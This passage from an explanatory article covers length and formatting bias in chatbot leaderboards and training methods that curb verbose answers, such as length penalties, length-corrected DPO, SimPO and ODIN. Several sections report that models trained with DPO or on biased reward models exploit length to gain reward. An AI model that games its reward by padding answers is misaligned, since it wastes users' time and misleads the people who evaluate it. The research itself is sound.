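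Length swayed Wu and Aji's crowd workers even when they scored accuracy by itself, so separate scores for accuracy and presentation may not solve the problem. Requiring voters to give reasons may work better, as it may have done in Social Arena, though the replies there were also very short. A public site that asked for written reasons would probably lose many of its volunteers.

### Different voters and longer conversations

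Experts notice more errors, but they don't necessarily prefer shorter answers, as Wu and Aji's experiment showed. Scale's users also favoured length and formatting, although 88.6% have a university degree and more than half have an advanced or professional one. However, a degree doesn't make someone an expert on the question being asked.

Arena's Expert leaderboard, which opened in November 2025, selects prompts but doesn't test voters. According to the Arena changelog, the leaderboard uses the 5.5% of prompts that show the most depth and specificity, but Arena (2026) says in a guide to its rankings that "expert contributors" create the prompts. People who write such prompts may well be better judges of the answers. But the arena's 2024 results for hard prompts showed that difficult questions alone don't remove the influence of style.

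Judging by Compar:IA, collecting votes from longer conversations would reduce the effect of formatting more than the effect of length. Scale collects votes in the middle of ordinary chats, and its users still preferred longer answers. Since March 2026, Arena has also turned 10% of one-to-one chats into battles, which tend to involve longer and harder requests.

For AI agents that carry out tasks, Arena has largely replaced votes with records of what users do. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, counts file downloads, repeated attempts and signs of disapproval, among other things. Goedecke distinguishes between using an answer and judging it, and these records come closer to measuring use. A decorative header should matter less to someone who needs a working file. But these measures also have faults. One originally gave a model credit for fixing a mistake after the user corrected it, so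 a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score. Arena changed the calculation in September 2026.

Personal rankings would let readers who dislike long answers find models that suit them. Jung and colleagues built a tool that recalculates the ranking when a user chooses which topics matter. Ten people tried it and found that it helped them look beyond the overall order. But the tool changes only the weight of each topic, so a programmer who wants short answers would still get a ranking that includes votes from programmers who like long ones. Ranking models from each person's own votes would solve this, but few people vote enough. On Scale's leaderboard, users with fewer than 20 battles account for 95.3% of the total.

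### The case for a raw ranking

A leaderboard's operators could instead leave the votes unadjusted and say that the ratings measure preference. A raw rating has a clear meaning because it predicts how often this group of voters will choose one model over another. The meaning of an adjusted rating depends on which features are controlled for. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that deciding what counts as a distorting factor is partly a matter of interpretation. Arena says in its post on factuality that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do" because a chatbot has to communicate well. On Compar:IA, controlling for style did not bring the ranking closer to independent benchmarks.

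These are good reasons to keep raw ratings available, but weaker reasons to make them the default. A label can correct a careful reader's impression, but companies and journalists tend to repeat the rank without the label. Meta, for example, quoted the experimental Maverick's raw score when it launched Llama 4. Even with a label on the ranking, a developer would still gain 43 points from one standard deviation of extra length.

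Publishing the raw and adjusted ratings side by side takes almost no extra work and would show readers which models depend most on the adjustment. Scale's report also lists each model's rank under each control separately. The thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 came joint second in the raw ranking, seventh when only loading time was controlled for, and third when only length or only formatting was controlled for. Somebody who doesn't mind waiting for an answer could reasonably ignore the seventh place. A company could still advertise whichever rank was higher, so the choice of default would still matter.

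## How can training keep answers from growing?

Developers can keep answers from growing by penalising length during training, or by removing the effect of length from the scores that a model trains on. In experiments with open models, both approaches limited length with little or no loss of quality. But a simple length penalty discourages useful detail as much as padding, and correcting one preference in a reward model can make others worse.

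### What needless length costs

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured needless length directly. They wrote 304 prompts that need only a very short answer: unclear messages such as "42", simple factual questions, and requests for one line of code. For each prompt they also wrote the shortest answer that would do, and counted how far a model went beyond it:

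excess = max(0, characters in the answer − characters in the shortest sufficient answer)

The shortest sufficient answer to "Who wrote 1984?" is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters, so a reply of 113 characters has an excess of 100. A model's score is the average of its median excesses on the three types of prompt.

Across 76 models, the scores ranged from 23 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1,427 for GLM-4.5. A model in the middle of the ranking wrote about 274 extra characters, which is roughly 45 words or 70 tokens. Reading them takes about 11 seconds at 240 words a minute. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a company that served a million such answers would pay $700 for the unneeded text. For a single answer, both the cost and the energy use are trivial. Borisov and colleagues cite estimates that a few dozen extra tokens use about as much energy as an LED bulb does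 in a few seconds.

Evidence that longer answers contain more mistakes is mixed. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2025), as summarised by Borisov and colleagues, found that wordy answers were often less accurate. Wordy answers also tended to show signs of uncertainty, so a model may ramble because it doesn't know the answer, in which case shortening the text wouldn't make it right. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared simulated conversations in which the same model worked on the same task, and found that most models did better when their replies were shorter. The paper suggests that long replies contain more assumptions, which confuse the model in later turns. But a conversation that is already going badly may also produce longer replies.

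*An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) found that the relation between wordiness and success varied by model, but it counted words in the models' reasoning, not in their final answers. Readers may not notice any extra mistakes in longer answers, since longer explanations raise their confidence whether or not the answer is right.

### A price per token

The simplest remedy subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token:

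adjusted reward = reward − α × number of tokens

Here are two invented questions about freezing rice, with α set at 0.01:

| Answer | Tokens | Reward | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I freeze it? Two clear sentences | 40 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Can I freeze it? The same advice, padded | 240 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| How do I freeze a big pot safely? No advice on cooling | 60 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| How do I freeze a big pot safely? Complete advice | 200 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

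For the first question, the reward model scores the padded answer too high, and the penalty puts the short one ahead. For the second, the same penalty gives an advantage to an answer that leaves out how to cool the rice safely.

With a smaller penalty, the better answer would score higher on both questions. The padded answer scores one point more than its rival and is 200 tokens longer, so any penalty above 1/200, or 0.005, per token ranks it lower. The complete answer is only 140 tokens longer than its rival and stays ahead if the penalty is below 1/140, or about 0.007. But if the complete answer were 280 tokens long, that limit would drop to about 0.0045, and no single penalty would work for both questions.

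The earlier illustration of how training amplifies a preference for length also shows what a penalty does on average. There, voters gave length a weight of b, and the average length rose by b·σl²/β. With a penalty of α, the change becomes

m = (b − α)·σl²/β

If α equals b, the average length does not change. If b and β are 0.25, σl is 1 and α is 0.35, the average falls from 200 words to 176. Quality improves by the same amount in every case in this illustration, whereas a stronger KL penalty would reduce that improvement as well as the growth in length.

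Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, found much the same when they trained Vicuna 7B, a small open model. A stronger KL penalty kept the model's answers from growing too long, but they then won fewer comparisons. A length penalty gave better results at a given length, and the paper's own method, which has the reward model score length separately, gave the best.

### Why DPO needs its own correction

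DPO has no separate reward to subtract a length penalty from. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, first showed that DPO exploits length anyway. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two sets of human preferences. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summaries. The model learned from these small differences to write answers about twice as long as those in the data.

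DPO gives every answer an implicit reward: β times the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer has become since training began. This reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on new answers the trained models wrote. A developer who checked for length bias only on the training data would have missed most of it.

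The correction adds a length term to the probability that DPO tries to raise:

P(preferred answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂ + α(l₁ − l₂)))

Here r₁ and l₁ are the implicit reward and length of the preferred answer, and r₂ and l₂ are those of the rejected one. The formula applies style control to training by attributing part of each win to length, which leaves less for the model to learn from. The developer chooses α, whereas style control estimates its coefficient from the votes.

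At the start of training, both answers have a reward of zero. With α at 0.01, a preferred answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one already has a 73% predicted chance of being preferred. The strength of DPO's update depends on the remaining 27%, compared with 50% in ordinary DPO. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the remainder is 73%, so the model learns most from pairs in which people chose the shorter answer.

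With this correction, answers stayed close to their original length. GPT-4, which judged the answers and tends to favour long text, still preferred them about as often as answers from ordinary DPO. Park and colleagues also compared models that wrote equally long answers, whose length was limited by either the length term or a strong KL penalty. The models with the length term had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries, which fits the illustration.

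The length term also let the model keep improving with longer training. Ordinary DPO almost doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the dialogue data. Its win rate peaked at that point, while its answers kept getting longer. The model trained with the length term improved steadily over two passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO picks up length first and then fails to learn subtler signs of quality.

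A later test by other researchers, reported in *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), found smaller benefits. On a version of Mistral 7B, the correction made answers about 10% shorter than ordinary DPO did and raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 15.1% to 17.4%. In three other set-ups, the win rate changed by less than one percentage point. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell in three of the four set-ups, in one case from 49.8% to 43.9%.

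*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead changes how DPO calculates an answer's probability, so that extra length counts for less. The paper reports answers 10% to 40% shorter, with better performance, especially in reasoning.

### Averaging over tokens

Meng and colleagues' method, SimPO, removes another way that length can affect training. A language model calculates the probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so the answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.5, this sum is −6.9 for 10 tokens and −13.9 for 20. A method that compares these sums directly puts the longer answer at a disadvantage. When people preferred the longer answer, training has to raise its probability a great deal to put it ahead, which teaches the model to favour long text.

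SimPO compares averages instead:

score = β × (log-probability of the answer) / (number of tokens)

In the example, both answers now average −0.69 before multiplication by β. The goal of training is then to put the preferred answer ahead by a fixed margin. Unlike DPO, SimPO needs no copy of the starting model for comparison.

SimPO with averaging gave answers up to 25% shorter than SimPO without it. Averaging also raised one Mistral model's length-controlled win rate from 11.9% to 21.5%, because the model wrote long, repetitive text without it. But SimPO's answers were still longer than ordinary DPO's in three of four set-ups, by up to 26%. SimPO therefore avoids a fault that comparing totals would introduce, but it doesn't reliably produce concise answers.

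Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO hardly exploits length, because its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate. But in one of the four main set-ups, the length-controlled rate was lower, at 32.1% compared with 34.8%. Ordinary DPO's length-controlled rate was higher than its raw rate in all four, so this comparison doesn't show that SimPO exploits length less than DPO does.

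Google's Gemma 2 9B rose from 36th place to 25th on Chatbot Arena after SimPO training, while its AlpacaEval answers became 17% longer. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval also rose from 51.1% to 72.4%, so length was probably not the main reason for the gain. The training pairs came from ArmoRM, one of the reward models that favoured bold text in *From Lists to Emojis*, so Gemma may also have learned to use more formatting.

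### Separate scores for length and quality

The method in *ODIN* removes length from the reward itself. Its reward model gives each answer two scores, one for quality and one for length, and learns to predict people's choices from their sum. A second training target separates the two by minimising

|correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

The lowest possible value is −1, when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. The developer then discards the length score and trains the language model on the quality score alone.

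The rank correlation between length and reward fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while agreement with people's choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Splitting the test pairs by which answer people preferred gives a less favourable picture:

| Pairs in which people preferred | Ordinary reward model correct | ODIN correct |
|---|---|---|
| The longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| The shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

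People preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs. These figures imply that the ordinary reward model chose it in about 78% of pairs and ODIN in about 73%, so ODIN still favoured the longer answer more often than people did. Training may not have detected this because it measures correlation across answers to many prompts, whereas people chose between two answers to the same prompt.

Eight college students preferred language models trained with ODIN to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. They compared pairs of models at three different answer lengths and chose the ODIN model each time. The two models in each pair wrote answers of similar length, so a preference for longer or shorter answers can't explain the result. The study was small, though, with 60 prompts per comparison.

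### Teaching a reward model with counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct reward models by changing their training data. They looked for pairs of answers in which neither had a particular fault, such as wordiness. They then used GPT-4o to add the fault to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to prefer the original winner to the flawed version.

Their measurements show why a correction seemed necessary. In pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, that feature's average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices but +0.36 with a reward model's. This difference comes partly from the training data, in which people had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers used one.

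Before the correction, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39.4% of test pairs, and afterwards on 32.5%. The average hides large differences between features:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Flattery | +3.8 points |
| Lists | +4.7 points |

The method had little effect on length and made the reward models worse at judging lists. The models had already favored lists about as much as people did, and the new pairs then trained them to score answers with lists lower. As with the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, the correction seems to have gone too far. A developer should therefore measure what people prefer before deciding which preferences to remove.

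The corrected reward models did about as well as before on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not use them to train a language model, so their results don't show whether such training would make answers shorter.

### What developers say and what tests show

AI companies also address length through written guidance and settings. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI asks for thorough answers but warns that redundant text wastes users' time and developers' money. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions for its Claude apps, and in 2025 it used them to tell Claude to avoid bullet points in reports and explanations unless the user asked for them, and to use emoji only if the user did. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave developers a verbosity setting with low, medium and high levels, and said the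 model used fewer unnecessary emoji than GPT-4o.

Borisov and colleagues provide an independent check on length, because they sent the same prompts to successive models. The table shows excess characters:

| Model | Overall | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 167 | 58 | 49 | 396 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 273 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 50 | 21 |
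| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200 | 133 | 181 | 286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | 284 | 130 | 442 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 540 | 391 | 196 | 1,033 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 226 | 335 | 87 | 257 |

OpenAI's newer models wrote much less than GPT-4o around a line of code, but three to five times as much in reply to unclear messages. Claude Sonnet's excess grew overall, while Gemini Pro's fell by more than half. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model than Sonnet, scored only 97, so one company's models can differ widely. The public version of Llama 4 Maverick came 55th of 76, with an excess of 343 characters, although Meta's chief executive had said it lacked the arena version's tuning.

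These results support the view that OpenAI made some kinds of answers shorter, but they don't test its claim about emoji. Borisov and colleagues ignored markdown symbols when they measured length, and they didn't count lists or emoji. They also sent their prompts without standing instructions, so the results don't show the effect of Anthropic's guidance in the Claude apps. Their leaderboard compares models with reasoning on and off, but not at different verbosity settings.

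The results also don't show a clear rise in needless length across the industry. Among 57 models with known release dates, newer ones wrote slightly more, with a correlation of 0.21. Release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation in length, and a correlation this weak could be due to chance. The newest models tested date from December 2025. Every prompt needed only a very short answer, so the trend could differ for requests that need a full explanation.
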